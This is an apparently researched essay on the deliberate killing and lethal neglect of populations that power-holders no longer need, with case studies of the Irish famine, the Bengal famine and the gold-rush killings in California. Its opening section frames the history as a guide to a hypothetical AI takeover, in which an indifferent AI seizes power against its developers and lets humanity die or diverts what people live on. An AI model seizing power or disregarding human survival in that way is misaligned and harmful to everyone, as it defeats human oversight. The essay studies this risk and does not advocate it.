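# Deliberate killing and lethal neglect of populations no longer needed

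## Three ways an unneeded population can die

Those who hold power over a population usually have some use for it. They tax it, conscript it, collect rent from it or sell what it makes. Sometimes that use ends, but the people still eat and occupy land, and their survival then depends on rulers or owners who gain nothing by it. Many populations have died in large numbers in roughly this position, including the rural poor of Ireland in the 1840s, the Native peoples of California in the decades around the gold rush, psychiatric patients in Germany and France during the Second World War, and the Jews whom the German occupiers shut into ghettos in Poland. Some were shot or gassed, and others starved because somebody had stopped their rations or put their land or food to another use.

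A newer form of the problem involves AI. Some AI researchers think that AI systems could one day seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions, an event known as an AI takeover. Machines might by then do most of the work that people do now. If the AI were also indifferent, meaning that its goals gave no weight, for or against, to whether people live, the whole human species would be a population that nobody in power needed. People disagree about whether such an AI would set out to kill people or would simply use up what they live on. The historical cases are the closest available record of how power-holders treat populations they don't need.

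An unneeded population can die in three ways. *Deliberate elimination* means killing its members on purpose, by direct violence or by conditions designed to kill, as when a mining company closes its pit and its guards shoot the families in the workers' camp. *Withdrawal of subsistence* means ending the food, relief or care on which a dependent population lives, as when a ministry cancels grain shipments to a settlement on a barren island to save money. *Resource diversion* means putting the land, food, energy or other goods that a population lives on to another use, as when a landowner dams a river to run a smelter and the farms downstream dry out. Deaths from withdrawal or diversion are called *lethal neglect* when those responsible foresee or ignore them but do not seek them.

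A population is no longer needed when its work is worth less to those in power than the cost of keeping it alive, or than the resources it occupies. Either condition can hold without the other. The ministry has to supply the islanders with grain every month. The farmers downstream feed themselves, cost the landowner nothing and may even pay him rent, but if the rent brings in 500 a year and the smelter would bring in 2,000, he does better without them. Those in power judge whether a population is needed, and they can be wrong. Their judgement can also change because the price of wool has risen or someone has built a machine, even if the people work exactly as before. Being unneeded is not fatal by itself, since most rich states feed millions of pensioners whose work brings the treasury nothing.

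Real cases rarely fit these definitions neatly. If the minister cancels the grain ships to save money, he is withdrawing subsistence. The same order is deliberate elimination if he wants the islanders gone and knows that cancelling ships draws less attention than sending soldiers, though the islanders die in the same way and over the same weeks. Officials seldom record their motive, and it can change. A minister might cancel the spring ships to balance a budget, read the reports of hunger over the summer, and then cancel the autumn ships because he wants the islanders gone. Withdrawal and diversion also overlap whenever the island's grain goes to an army instead.

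### Aid, protection and land

Moral philosophers have long argued over a small-scale version of this problem, which is whether someone who removes what is keeping another person alive kills them or lets them die. Jeff McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, looked for the criteria that people use in such cases. Two of his examples, which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, lead to opposite judgments. In one, a man jumps from a burning building, a firefighter sets up a self-standing net beneath him and hurries off to other work, and the man's enemy takes the net away. The enemy has killed him. In the other, you learn that your accountant has misunderstood you and is about to sign away a tenth of your income to save lives in a poor and distant village. You phone and stop him, and the villagers die. Hardly anyone would say that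 you killed them, although you, like the enemy, removed something that would have saved lives.

McMahan argues that removing aid counts as letting die only if the person who removes it also provided it, and the aid either still needs that person's contribution or has not yet begun to work. He counts removing a protection that somebody else provided, or that the victim already had, as killing.

On this test, the ministry that stops sending its own grain lets the islanders die, since it was the provider and they needed another ship each month to survive. The landowner who dams the river kills the farmers, because the river was there before him, was already watering their fields, and would have continued to do so without his help. Sunlight is an even clearer case, because every farm depends on it and no ruler supplies it. Anyone who shaded a people's fields would be taking away a protection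 they already had. By McMahan's criteria, depriving a people of land or sunlight is closer to killing than to letting die, even if whoever does it wants only the land or the light.

The test is hard to apply to historical cases because governments often create the dependence that they later stop paying for. Suppose the ministry had moved the islanders to their barren rock by force. McMahan's 1993 wording covers only an agent who did not cause the need for aid. In a later book, *The Ethics of Killing*, he argued that stopping the aid is, taken alone, still letting die, but that whoever caused the need has let his own earlier act become a killing. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), a critique of his account, includes both statements, and they lead to much the same conclusion about a government that uproots people and then starves them.

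That critique objects mainly to McMahan's use of ownership. He treats aid as requiring more from the provider, even when the provider need not act further, so long as it uses resources that "properly belong" to him. His critics reply that this classification depends on a prior moral judgement, because he calls a withdrawal "letting die" when he already thinks it permissible. The objection is stronger for populations than for patients. A landlord with a legal title can describe eviction as the end of his own generosity, while tenants whose grandparents cleared the fields will say that he is taking what is theirs. McMahan's test cannot settle that dispute, since applying it requires already knowing to whom the land properly belongs.

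The critics propose asking what would have happened if the agent had made no decision at all. If the death would have happened anyway, he let it happen. Otherwise, he caused it. This avoids the question of ownership but makes the answer depend on office procedure. If the grain ships sail under a standing order, a minister who cancels the order causes the deaths. If each sailing needs his signature and he doesn't sign, he merely lets the islanders die. It is hard to believe that this difference in procedure is important.

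Timothy Hall, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, puts these cases in a third category, "denials of resources", whose wrongness depends largely on who had a right to the resource. This category seems to fit famines and clearances best, because the parties nearly always disagree about whose grain or land it was. Some philosophers doubt that the distinction between killing and letting die matters morally. James Rachels, in *Killing and Starving to Death*, argued that letting people starve is just as bad as killing them, and McMahan himself ended his paper unsure of his position. He asked, in a passage that Stafforini reproduces in *doing and allowing*, whether the way a person acts on a single occasion could really matter more than the whole life that is lost.

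### Intent and knowledge in law

Lawyers sort the same deaths by a different criterion, namely what the perpetrator wanted or knew.

Article II of the Genocide Convention of 1948 lists five acts that amount to genocide if the perpetrator means to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as a group, either wholly or partly. They include killing its members and, under point (c), deliberately making the group live in conditions "calculated to bring about its physical destruction". Starvation fits that wording reasonably well. David Marcus (2003), in *Famine Crimes in International Law*, notes that drafters at the International Criminal Court expressly included depriving people of food among these conditions, and that commentators have called deliberate famines genocides.

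The difficulty is the intent requirement. Judges and the UN's International Law Commission have held that the perpetrator must aim to destroy the group, and that knowing what a policy will probably do to it is not enough. Marcus gives an example from the legal scholar Alexander Greenawalt that closely fits resource diversion. Half of Paraguay's Aché people died between 1962 and 1972, during a campaign to free their land for economic development. Greenawalt reads the law of genocide as not covering this case, because the government's professed goal was development. The list of protected groups also omits economic and political groups, so the Convention does not protect a population that those in power single out only because it is poor, idle or useless to them, however they kill it.

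The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, closes part of that gap. Its Article 7 makes extermination a crime against humanity and defines it to include intentionally inflicting conditions of life, such as "the deprivation of access to food and medicine", calculated to destroy part of a population. The victims can belong to any civilian population. The act must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, but Marcus explains that, for crimes against humanity generally, judges can infer a plan from the scale of what happened without finding a written order. Purpose still matters because of the word "calculated", although the Statute's general rule on intent is looser and extends to a person who is aware that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Lawyers can argue about how far that rule loosens the definition of extermination,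 and therefore about whether a court could convict an official who knowingly starved people without wanting them dead.

Marcus thought that existing law was too scattered to deal with famine and proposed a scale of four degrees. In the fourth degree, the lowest, a government is too incompetent or corrupt to respond to a drought or a jump in prices. A third-degree government could respond but does not, because it is indifferent. In the second degree, officials cause a famine through their own policies and recklessly continue them after learning that people are starving. In the first degree, the government deliberately uses hunger to annihilate a population that it finds troublesome. Marcus wanted only the first and second degrees to count as crimes. The scale ranks governments by their state of mind, since the victims die of starvation in all four degrees.

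On this scale, an indifferent government falls in the third degree only when the famine has a cause other than its own policies, such as a failed harvest. If its own dams, quotas or exports are causing the hunger and it continues them after learning of the deaths, it falls in the more serious second degree, even if it is just as indifferent.

The boundary at the top of the scale is less firm than Marcus makes it sound. He describes a first-degree offender as someone determined to exterminate a population, but his formal definition requires only that the person "knowingly" create, inflict or prolong the conditions of starvation. In the 1990s, the North Korean government cut off food shipments to parts of the country. A United States Institute of Peace report, which Marcus quotes, concluded that the government kept imported food from people there because it did not see them as "critical to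 the survival of the state", a plain description of an unneeded population. Marcus calls the cut-off a first-degree famine crime, but a few pages later he says that the government has given no sign of wishing to exterminate these people and so did not commit genocide. He evidently considers knowledge enough for a first-degree famine crime but not for genocide.

According to the World Peace Foundation's *Social theory of genocidal starvation* (2025), scholars of comparative politics have taken up his proposal more than lawyers have. It is useful for describing governments whether or not a prosecutor ever adopts it.

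McMahan's test concerns how a death came about, while the legal tests concern whom to punish and for what, so they can rank the same two people in opposite orders. On McMahan's account, a minister who stops his own ministry's grain ships because he wants the islanders dead has let them die, but a prosecutor could charge him with extermination. The landowner with the dam, who thinks only about his smelter, has killed the farmers on McMahan's account. Yet he is not a *génocidaire*, and he reaches the second degree on Marcus's scale only once he knows that people are starving and leaves the dam in place.

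### Questions to put to each case

Intent is hard to determine from archives, and nobody can observe it in an AI that does not yet exist. Other facts are easier to establish and help explain why one unneeded population starved while soldiers shot another.

What was the population's work worth to those in power, and had its value recently fallen? People whose work is still valuable have something to bargain with, and some officials will argue for keeping them alive. Who paid for the population's upkeep? A ruler saves nothing by neglecting people who feed themselves, but people who depend on a ration die if he simply stops authorizing it. What did the population have that others wanted? Psychiatric patients had beds and a claim on food, and other populations have held whole valleys.

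Whether those in power thought a population was dangerous is a separate question, because fear can be a reason to kill even people who cost nothing and own nothing. Their beliefs at the time matter even if they were wrong, since officials have acted on rumours of revolt and theories of contagion.

Finally, the number of deaths and their speed can differ, and a higher death toll does not always mean faster killing. A famine can kill more people than a massacre, but it usually takes months or years, while the victims of a massacre may have a few hours. During a famine, a government may fall or change its mind, relief may arrive from outside, and some of the hungry will walk away, steal or fight.

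## Ireland, 1845–52, and Bengal, 1943: relief withdrawn and food diverted

Potato blight reached Ireland in the autumn of 1845. It destroyed about a third of that year's crop and nearly all of the next, and after a year's respite it ruined most of the 1848 harvest. About one million people died, out of a population of some 8.5 million. Potatoes failed across Europe in the same decade, and people also died in the Low Countries and parts of Germany, but no other place suffered a catastrophe like Ireland's. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda, in *Ireland's Great Famine*, blames the dependence of the Irish poor on a single crop, and a government that did too little when the crop failed.

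### Wages in potatoes

Most Irish farm labourers worked in return for the use of a small plot where they could grow potatoes, and they received hardly any cash. A grown man ate four or five kilos of potatoes a day for most of the year, and on this diet the Irish poor were healthier and lived longer than the poor elsewhere in Europe. About a third of the population ate almost nothing else. Ó Gráda (2018), in *The Next World and the New World*, estimates that the agricultural workforce numbered over a million and that most of them were paid in this way.

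The blight destroyed labourers' wages along with their food. One witness told a House of Lords committee in 1847 that farmers could not replace the "Potato Currency". Labour now cost them more, so they cut back on tillage, which needs far more workers than grazing cattle. The labourers' upkeep had risen above the value of their work, and the ground they lived on could earn more as pasture. Peter Gray's *The triumph of dogma ideology and famine relief* reports that Nassau Senior, one of the leading economists of the day, concluded that Ireland now had a redundant mass of two million people.

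Landlords had reasons to want fewer tenants. Their rents fell by as much as a third, and many were already deep in debt. One peer claimed in January 1847 that Irish landlords as a class owed about £100 million. A smallholder without a crop could not pay rent, but a grazier might rent the same land. In the long run landlords gained from the loss of population. Ó Gráda finds that higher relative prices for land-intensive produce and prompter rents more than made up for their losses. The surviving labourers also gained, because employers had fewer of them to choose from.

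### From public works to the workhouse

The government first offered the hungry paid work. At its peak in spring 1847, the scheme employed 700,000 people, one in twelve of the population, on projects such as roads. Local taxpayers and the central government were to share the cost. The pay was too low to feed a family, bad weather reduced working days, and the weakest people could not work at all. Underfed men in thin clothes spent the winter outdoors and caught each other's diseases. One works official pleaded with the prime minister, Lord John Russell, to pay the poor to stay in their hovels instead. Ó Gráda puts the cost of the 1846–47 works at £4.5 million, while RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, puts it at £5 million.

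In January 1847 ministers agreed to feed people directly. Parliament passed the Act in February, and nearly two thousand local committees began to buy, cook and hand out food. By July they were feeding about three million people a day, over a third of the population. Hunger and disease fell sharply. Some of the improvement was seasonal, and thin meal gruel was a poor diet for people already weak from hunger, but Ó Gráda, who allows for the season, still calls the achievement undeniable. The kitchens also cost less than ministers had expected. Large imports from America meant there was plenty of food to buy.

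By the summer of 1847, the British state had shown that it could keep a third of Ireland's people alive. In mid-August, ministers closed the soup kitchens everywhere except in a few devastated districts. They expected a good harvest and feared that people who got free food would lose the habit of working for it. That autumn's potatoes were healthy, but people had planted very few.

From then on the hungry had to turn to the poor law, under which 130 workhouses gave relief at the expense of local ratepayers. An Act of June 1847 made Irish ratepayers bear the entire cost of relief, although the districts with the most paupers had the least property to tax. The workhouse at Kenmare in County Kerry had room for five hundred people, and the local board tried to admit no more. By December 1848 it housed over two thousand, many in rented buildings, and by April 1851 more than 3,300. About a quarter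 of the famine's deaths took place in workhouses, mostly from infectious disease.

The same Act let the boards feed people outside the workhouse when it was full, but only those who held no more than a quarter of an acre. William Gregory, a landlord, had proposed the rule. A family with three acres and no crop had to either go without relief or give up nearly all its land, which left it no farm to return to afterwards. A landlord who wanted the holding for cattle could wait for the family to give it up. Gray calls the amended Act "a charter for clearance and consolidation" and finds that most of the cabinet supported the rule as a way to move Ireland faster towards large farms on the English model.

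Peter Ward, a priest in the mountain parish of Partry in the west, described its effects on a single district in his letters. In May 1849 he reported 1,900 dead and more than 700 families wandering about "without food, clothing or shelter". Ó Gráda checked these numbers against the census and thinks them plausible. On nearby Drumcoggy Mountain the population fell by almost two-thirds during the famine, and the number of houses also fell.

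The Treasury spent about £8 million, nearly 2 per cent of the United Kingdom's annual income, before it stopped funding relief. It intended most of this as loans for the Irish to repay. In August 1849, two years after the soup kitchens closed, some 870,000 people still depended on the poor law.

### Why ministers stopped

Ministers knew that people would die. In August 1847 Lord Clarendon, who headed the administration in Dublin, warned Russell that they would be "equally blamed for keeping [the Irish] alive or letting them die". Clarendon soon came to think that saving lives had to come first and begged London for more money. Charles Wood, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, refused, saying that the British had made up their minds "to pay no more for Irish landlords".

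Gray explains the refusals mainly by doctrine. Wood and Charles Trevelyan, the Treasury official who controlled relief spending, belonged to a group Gray calls moralists. They believed that Irish people of every class had brought poverty on themselves, and that God had sent the blight as an opportunity to reform them. In *The Irish Crisis*, his account of the famine, Trevelyan predicted that posterity would date from it "a salutary revolution in the habits of a nation". On this view, feeding people for too long would have undermined the reform. The government also faced political and financial pressure to limit relief. The 1847 election strengthened the radicals who wanted to cut spending, a banking crash followed in October, and Russell decided that his party had lost seats by doing too much for Ireland.

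Historians still disagree about what to call this. Christine Kinealy and David Nally argue that officials used the famine to remake Irish society. Others stress incompetence or lack of money, and one recent argument is that Britain felt unable to borrow for relief after early 1847. Ó Gráda replies that this argument is still about what people chose to do. He makes more allowance than Gray for the size of the task, since no relief could restore a way of life built on the potato, but he thinks the government's parsimony must have raised the death rate.

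Incompetence explains the winter of 1846–47 fairly well, but not 1848 and 1849, because by then ministers had run a scheme that worked and had closed it. The charge of genocide also has a weakness, because a government that wanted to destroy the Irish would hardly have fed three million of them in the summer of 1847. Still, accepting deaths was sometimes close to wanting them. Wood thought the population had to fall before Ireland could be safe, and in 1849 he described the fall to Parliament as an adjustment brought about by death and emigration. Closing the scheme seems best described as doctrinaire neglect, which is a third-degree famine crime on Marcus's scale. The quarter-acre rule, which made hunger worse, arguably belongs in the second degree.

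### Ways out of the famine

About a million people left Ireland, which improved their own chances of survival and reduced competition for food and relief among those who stayed. The number of Irish-born people in the United States quadrupled between 1840 and 1850, to nearly a million, and Britain took in over 300,000.

The poorest could not emigrate, because a passage to America cost an agricultural labourer more than half a year's wages. The people whom Irish employers needed least were therefore the least able to leave. In 1847 some landlords and politicians asked the government to help send 1.5 million people to Canada over three years. Ministers replied that public money would drive out private help, push up fares and tempt people into the workhouses to qualify. Ó Gráda estimates that half of what the government spent on the public works would have paid for 200,000 people to emigrate.

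Two small schemes suggest how they might have fared. Lord Lansdowne paid for his poorest Kerry tenants to sail to New York, where most of them arrived penniless and illiterate. Those who opened accounts at one savings bank there typically made a first deposit of $99, compared with $60 for Irish customers in general. They remained in slum housing, but they coped. Between 1848 and 1850 the colonial secretary, Earl Grey, had over four thousand orphan girls shipped to Australia from Irish workhouses, where they had been a burden on the rates. They were in demand in Sydney because the colonists were short of servants, and men in their twenties, thirties and early forties outnumbered women of the same ages by almost two to one.

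Emigrants also depended on the goodwill of people where they arrived. Australian colonists, who were paying for Grey's scheme, complained about the girls' behaviour and religion until it ended. In Britain, local authorities sent back 67,513 Irish paupers between 1847 and 1853, after Parliament made removal easier.

Private charity also helped, especially from Catholics abroad and from the Quakers, but much of it stopped as donors lost interest. In the Scottish Highlands, where people also lived partly on potatoes, outside help and wealthier landlords made more of a difference than in Ireland. The owners of the Sutherland estate, notorious for evicting tenants a generation earlier, spent £18,000 on relief in the 1840s. The Highlands had fewer people to feed and depended less on the potato, so the comparison somewhat overstates what their landlords achieved.

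### Sen's entitlement theory

A century later, famine struck Bengal, another territory under British rule, with about 60 million people. The province lost its usual imports of Burmese rice when Japan occupied Burma in 1942, and a cyclone damaged its main rice crop that October. By the summer of 1943 people were dying in the streets. The official inquiry put the deaths at about 1.5 million. The inquiry member mainly responsible for that figure later decided it was too low, and the economist Amartya Sen (1981) shows in *Poverty and famines* that the inquiry's own method leads to about three million. Published estimates run from about 800,000 to 3.8 million.

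Sen's book is better known for its theory of why people starve, which he had already applied to Bengal in *Starvation and Exchange Entitlements* (1977). Everyone has some endowment, such as land, tools or the ability to work. A person's *exchange entitlement* is the set of combinations of goods he can get with his endowment, through production or trade, given the prices, wages and laws of the time. Any social security he can claim also counts. He starves if none of these combinations includes enough food.

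This can happen because he loses his endowment, for instance when a peasant sells his land. It can also happen while his endowment stays the same, because *E* has changed. If someone sells only one thing, in quantity *q* at price *p*, and food costs *r* per unit, the most food he can obtain is *qp/r*. That amount shrinks if he finds fewer buyers, if his price falls or if food becomes more expensive. Sen calls this a *trade entitlement failure*. An Irish labourer whose potatoes rotted suffered a *direct* entitlement failure, because he lost food he had grown himself.

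The theory deliberately covers only what people can get legally, because in most modern famines the police have protected property from the hungry. In Bengal, for example, people died in front of well-stocked food shops.

Sen's figures for unskilled male farm labourers around Bolpur, in western Bengal, show how the change worked. Rice was sold there by the seer, a weight of about two pounds.

| Month | Day's wage (rupees) | Price of rice (rupees per seer) | Rice that a day's wage bought (seers) |
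|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 2.6 |
| November 1942 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| May 1943 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.6 |
| January 1944 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 1.7 |

In December 1941 a labourer's daily wage bought about 5.3 pounds of rice. An adult needs roughly a pound a day to survive, so he could feed himself, his wife, their children and perhaps a parent. By May 1943 his wage had risen by a third, but rice cost more than five times as much, and a day's pay bought about 1.3 pounds. If he found work that day and spent all his pay on rice, he could feed himself and almost nobody else. Labourers also earned much of their income at the winter harvest, so by early summer many were living on wages fixed before the worst of the price rise.

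Surveys after the famine largely match the theory's predictions about which groups would suffer most. Peasants who grew rice had rice to eat, and between January 1943 and May 1944 only 1.3 per cent of peasant and sharecropping families became destitute, compared with 4.6 per cent of agricultural labourers' families and 9.6 per cent of fishermen's. In five villages of Faridpur district, 40 per cent of the labourers' families had disappeared altogether by the end of 1943. Barbers starved too, because in the summer of 1943 the price of a haircut bought less than a fifth of the rice it had bought in December 1941.

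### Rice for Calcutta

War spending caused part of the price rise. The government was building bases and buying supplies on an enormous scale, and it paid for much of this with newly printed money. Soldiers, builders and factory workers had more to spend on food, but most farm labourers did not. Richer buyers can deprive poor people of food by outbidding them, without seizing anything, and machines that bid for land could deprive people of it in the same way.

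The authorities also intervened directly on behalf of the workers they needed. Calcutta's factories and workshops produced more than half of India's war output, and officials called their workers "priority classes". From August 1942 the government helped employers supply their staff with cheap food. One scheme covered 620,000 employees of firms connected with the Bengal Chamber of Commerce, others covered 170,000 more, and public bodies such as the railways and the port provided for another 300,000. Together these schemes protected over a million workers, and their dependants, from starvation. In late December 1942 officials seized rice from mills and warehouses around the city. In March 1943, after three attempts to buy rice at controlled prices had failed, the government sent its buyers into the countryside to buy at the market price, however high, and rural prices rose sharply.

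From May 1942, officials who feared a Japanese landing removed about 40,000 tons of rice from three coastal districts to keep it from an invader. This was a small amount compared with a harvest of several million tons, and merchants later sold most of it elsewhere in Bengal, chiefly in Calcutta. Officials also removed or destroyed boats that could carry more than ten passengers. Fishermen needed those boats for their living, and traders needed them to move rice by river. The loss of the boats helps explain why fishermen fared worst of all.

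In January 1943 ministers in London, who had other uses for the ships, turned down most of an Indian request for 600,000 tons of wheat. Ten days later the Viceroy, the head of British government in India, told Bengal's premier to find more rice for Ceylon "even if Bengal itself went short". The war cabinet discussed the famine on 31 July and offered at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat and 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley. In September it refused to divert ships before the next Indian harvest. Leo Amery, the minister for India, had argued for more food. *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (Ó Gráda, 2010) quotes his diary, in which he conceded that Churchill might be right, from the point of view of the war, to think "the starvation of anyhow under-fed Bengalis is less serious than sturdy Greeks". This remark comes close to explicitly ranking lives by their usefulness, though Amery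 added that Churchill made too little allowance for Britain's sense of responsibility for its empire.

Some of the hungry walked to Calcutta, where charities and later the government ran kitchens. Sen thinks they had a better chance there than anywhere else in Bengal. At least 100,000 starving or sick people were in the city in October 1943. At the end of that month the government passed an ordinance to remove them to camps outside the city. Food from the rest of India could have helped, but other provinces had restricted exports. In early June rice cost over 30 rupees a maund (about 82 pounds) in one Bengali market and just over 6 rupees in Sind, on the other side of India. The government in Delhi had planned to send Bengal 370,000 tons of rice over the year from December 1942, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months.

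Relief improved late in 1943, after newspapers printed photographs of the dying in August, and far more wheat and rice arrived in the last three months of the year. Sen has argued that famines are unlikely in democracies because a free press and the fear of losing elections force governments to act. Bengal's censored wartime press fits his claim, but Ireland fits it less well. British newspapers reported the Irish famine freely and Russell answered to an elected parliament, but the voters he feared were people in Britain who did not want to pay for relief.

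### How much rice there was

Sen's most disputed claim is that Bengal had enough food in 1943. He estimates that the supply from crops and imports that year was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years. After correcting for underreporting, wheat imports and population growth, he puts the supply per person about 9 per cent above that of 1941, when there was no famine. If he is right, rationing could have saved nearly everyone.

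Calcutta's protected workers numbered about a million, plus their families, in a province of 60 million, and they could not have eaten enough extra rice to account for the difference. Sen therefore also points to hoarding. He argues that farmers and traders expected prices to keep rising and held back an unusual amount of rice after the winter harvest of 1942–43.

The government also believed the hoards existed. In June 1943 it set up food committees and hired thirty thousand temporary workers to search the countryside, and in August officials inspected homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah. According to Ó Gráda, they found very little. The stocks in the districts came to just over 300,000 tons, less than a fortnight's food for the province, and their owners meant to eat that rice. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, only 43 concerned rice. Ó Gráda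 adds that speculators holding rice would have had to sell it once the next harvest came in, which should have made prices fall further than they did.

The economist Peter Bowbrick and the historian Mark Tauger go further and argue that Bengal was seriously short of food. Tauger believes that fungal disease destroyed far more of the 1942 crop than officials realised. Bowbrick, in *Professor Sen's explanations examined*, disputes the inflation argument on the grounds that workers' cost of living rose at much the same rate in Bengal as in the rest of India until the cyclone and the halt in trade between provinces, which points to a loss of supply rather than wartime spending. He also thinks that the view Sen later took misled the authorities at the time. In *The Bengal Famine* he describes officials who were convinced that there was no real shortage and kept releasing grain onto the Calcutta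 market to frighten speculators into selling. Sen blames officials for nearly the opposite mistake. In his account, they judged the food supply fairly accurately, saw no great shortage and so failed to notice that labourers could no longer buy food.

The failed searches are the best evidence in the dispute, and they count against Sen, although small stocks in millions of farmhouses would have been easy to miss. A moderate shortage seems likely. Even in a normal year, Bengal's rice crop was only about a pound per adult per day, so a modest loss was enough to leave many people without food. But a shortage does not explain who went hungry. Sen's figures on wages and destitution and the case for sending ships both hold up whichever side is right about the harvest. Sen himself thought large imports were needed to break the famine.

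Bengal's farm labourers were a low priority, but unlike many Irish labourers, they were still needed to harvest the rice. The winter crop at the end of 1943 was excellent, and Sen describes the year's harvest as the largest in Bengal's history, even though hunger and disease had killed or weakened much of the workforce. The war cabinet needed shells from Calcutta in 1943 far more than it needed any individual harvester. Farm work was also seasonal, and those who profited from it at harvest did not have to feed the labourers for the rest of the year. There were so many labourers that an employer who let one starve in July could hire another in December.

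## California, 1846–73: killing for land

Like Bengal's employers, ranchers in Mexican California could replace individual labourers but not their Native workforce as a whole. About 150,000 Native people and some 7,300 others lived there in 1845. In *Unholy Traffic in Human Blood and Souls*, the historian Benjamin Madley (2014) describes large estates that ran almost entirely on Native labour, much of it forced. Perhaps 4,000 people lived on these estates in 1840. Most other Native Californians fed themselves, chiefly on acorns, salmon and game.

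The United States seized California in 1846, and its officers soon found that the ranches could not run without Native workers. They banned slavery but ordered Native people in the settlements to find a master. From November 1847, any Native person who left a ranch or town without an employer's certificate risked arrest as a horse thief. Madley points out that the certificates also made it easier for settlers to tell whom they could kill or kidnap without offending the authorities.

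News of gold reached San Francisco in May 1848. At first it made Native workers more valuable, because settlers left their farms for the diggings and new arrivals preferred to mine for themselves. Then at least 68,000 immigrants came in 1849 alone. Madley and the historian Jeffrey Ostler (2021), in *Denial of Genocide in the California Gold Rush Era*, give these estimates of the population:

| Year | Native people | Others |
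|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 150,000 | 7,300 |
| 1850 | 100,000 | 93,000 |
| 1860 | 35,000 | 362,000 |
| 1870 | 30,000 | 553,000 |

Many immigrants saw Native labour as unfair competition with free white men. William Case, who arrived in 1849, called the killing of Nisenan people around Coloma "rough and terrible", but he thought it had helped free labour replace the old system of "proprietors and peons". A law-review article, *Native Americans and Civic Identity*, finds a similar split in the legal disputes of the time, between Californians who wanted to keep the Spanish and Mexican arrangements and others who would have preferred to isolate all Native people.

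### Forced labour in the ranching districts

California's first legislature helped employers obtain Native labor through the Act for the Government and Protection of Indians, passed in April 1850. Any resident citizen could have a Native person arrested for loitering, begging or visiting places that sold liquor. If a magistrate agreed that the prisoner was a vagrant, he had to order an officer to hire the prisoner out to the highest bidder within twenty-four hours, for up to four months. Settlers could also take custody of Native children and keep their earnings until the girls turned fifteen and the boys eighteen. Johnston-Dodds (2002) notes in *Early California Laws and Policies Related to California Indians* that no court could convict a white man on Native testimony.

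In Los Angeles, officials sold prisoners every week. Vineyard owners paid one to three dollars for a week's work, and the worker received a third of the money, usually as brandy. The marshal could then arrest him again for drunkenness. Horace Bell, a lawyer who described the sales, wrote that these workers generally lived no more than one to three years. Los Angeles had 3,693 Native residents in 1850 and 219 in 1870.

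Farmers elsewhere took workers for the harvest and turned them out afterwards, when the season for gathering their own food had passed. Eighteen people starved in this way after the 1852 harvest on a ranch near San Francisco Bay.

Madley calls such workers disposable and attributes their treatment partly to their low price. A settler rarely paid more than $200 for a Native captive and often paid less than $50, whereas a slave in the American South cost hundreds of dollars and sometimes well over a thousand. Southern owners therefore had a financial reason to keep slaves fairly healthy. At Clear Lake, north of San Francisco, the ranchers Andrew Kelsey and Charles Stone barely fed their Pomo and Wappo workers and forbade them to hunt or fish. About twenty old people starved there in one winter. In 1849 Kelsey's brother Benjamin took between fifty and a hundred of the men to the goldfields.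 He sold the provisions to other miners, fell ill and abandoned the workers. Probably no more than ten got home.

### Killing in the north

Mexican ranchers had employed few Native people in the mountains of the far north, and the newcomers there mostly wanted the land. Miners, farmers and stockmen occupied the valleys and destroyed salmon runs and the oaks that supplied acorns. Some Native people who were left hungry took settlers' cattle, and settlers attacked their villages in return, so the diversion of resources led to deliberate killing. Ostler lists massacres in the north-western counties of Humboldt, Mendocino, Del Norte, Trinity and Siskiyou, and in Shasta and Tehama to the east.

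In 1858 government officials put the number of Yuki people in Round Valley, in Mendocino County, at 3,000. An army captain, Edward Johnson, reported the following May that white men had killed some 600 of them in a year. From September 1859 a company under Walter Jarboe hunted them with the formal approval of Governor John Weller. Jarboe told Weller that "nothing short of extermination" would rid the country of the Yuki, and by January he claimed to have killed 283 warriors. A federal agent reported that Jarboe killed people "without regard to age or sex", so the total may have been closer to the 400 that a San Francisco newspaper reported. Weller had warned Jarboe not to exterminate a whole tribe. He eventually disbanded the company, but he thanked its men for how they had conducted the campaign.

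In 1860 settlers attacked several Wiyot villages around Humboldt Bay at the same time. The Wiyot numbered about 800, and the attackers killed at least 153 of them.

Native people in the north still had value as labour, especially if they were young. Raiders killed parents and sold the children for $30 to $200 each. In April 1860 the legislature let judges bind Native children to employers without their parents' consent, and boys under fourteen could be held until they were twenty-five. The demographer Sherburne Cook estimated that kidnappers took three or four thousand children between 1852 and 1867. George Hanson, the federal superintendent of Indian affairs for northern California, explained in 1861 how this trade led to wider killing. Native people retaliated for the kidnappings by killing cattle, troops and volunteers pursued them, and kidnappers followed the soldiers to seize more children.

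### Burnett's message and the militia bills

Peter Burnett, the state's first governor, told the legislature on 7 January 1851 to expect "a war of extermination" to continue "until the Indian race becomes extinct". He expressed "painful regret" and said nobody had the power to prevent it. In a passage that Red Lake Nation News (2016) reprints, Burnett argued that a settler who works all day cannot also sit up all night to watch his belongings, and that after a few robberies he grows desperate and resolves to exterminate the thieves.

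By then Burnett had called out the militia twice. One of those times, in October 1850, he ordered the sheriff of El Dorado County to raise 200 men to punish attacks near the emigrant trail. The state paid the volunteers at rates that federal officials considered exorbitant, and in 1851 the legislature authorised a loan of $500,000 for a war fund.

Johnston-Dodds found claims of $843,573 for the expeditions of 1850–52 and $449,606 for those of 1854–59, a total of about $1.29 million. In 1861 Congress agreed to repay $229,988 of the second sum, just over half. Other estimates of state spending are higher. Ostler gives $1.5 million for the 1850s, and Blakemore, writing for History.com, attributes to Madley a total of about $1.7 million. The settlers who gained the land thus paid less than the public did for the killing that cleared it.

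The regular army also took part. Some officers tried to protect Native communities from settlers, but Ostler estimates that soldiers killed 1,300 to 2,300 people between 1851 and 1873.

In 1851 and 1852 federal commissioners negotiated eighteen treaties with 119 Native communities. The treaties offered an alternative to killing, but California's legislators mostly opposed them and the Senate never ratified them. The federal government later opened small reservations, where residents were supposed to support themselves by farming.

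### How much of the decline was killing

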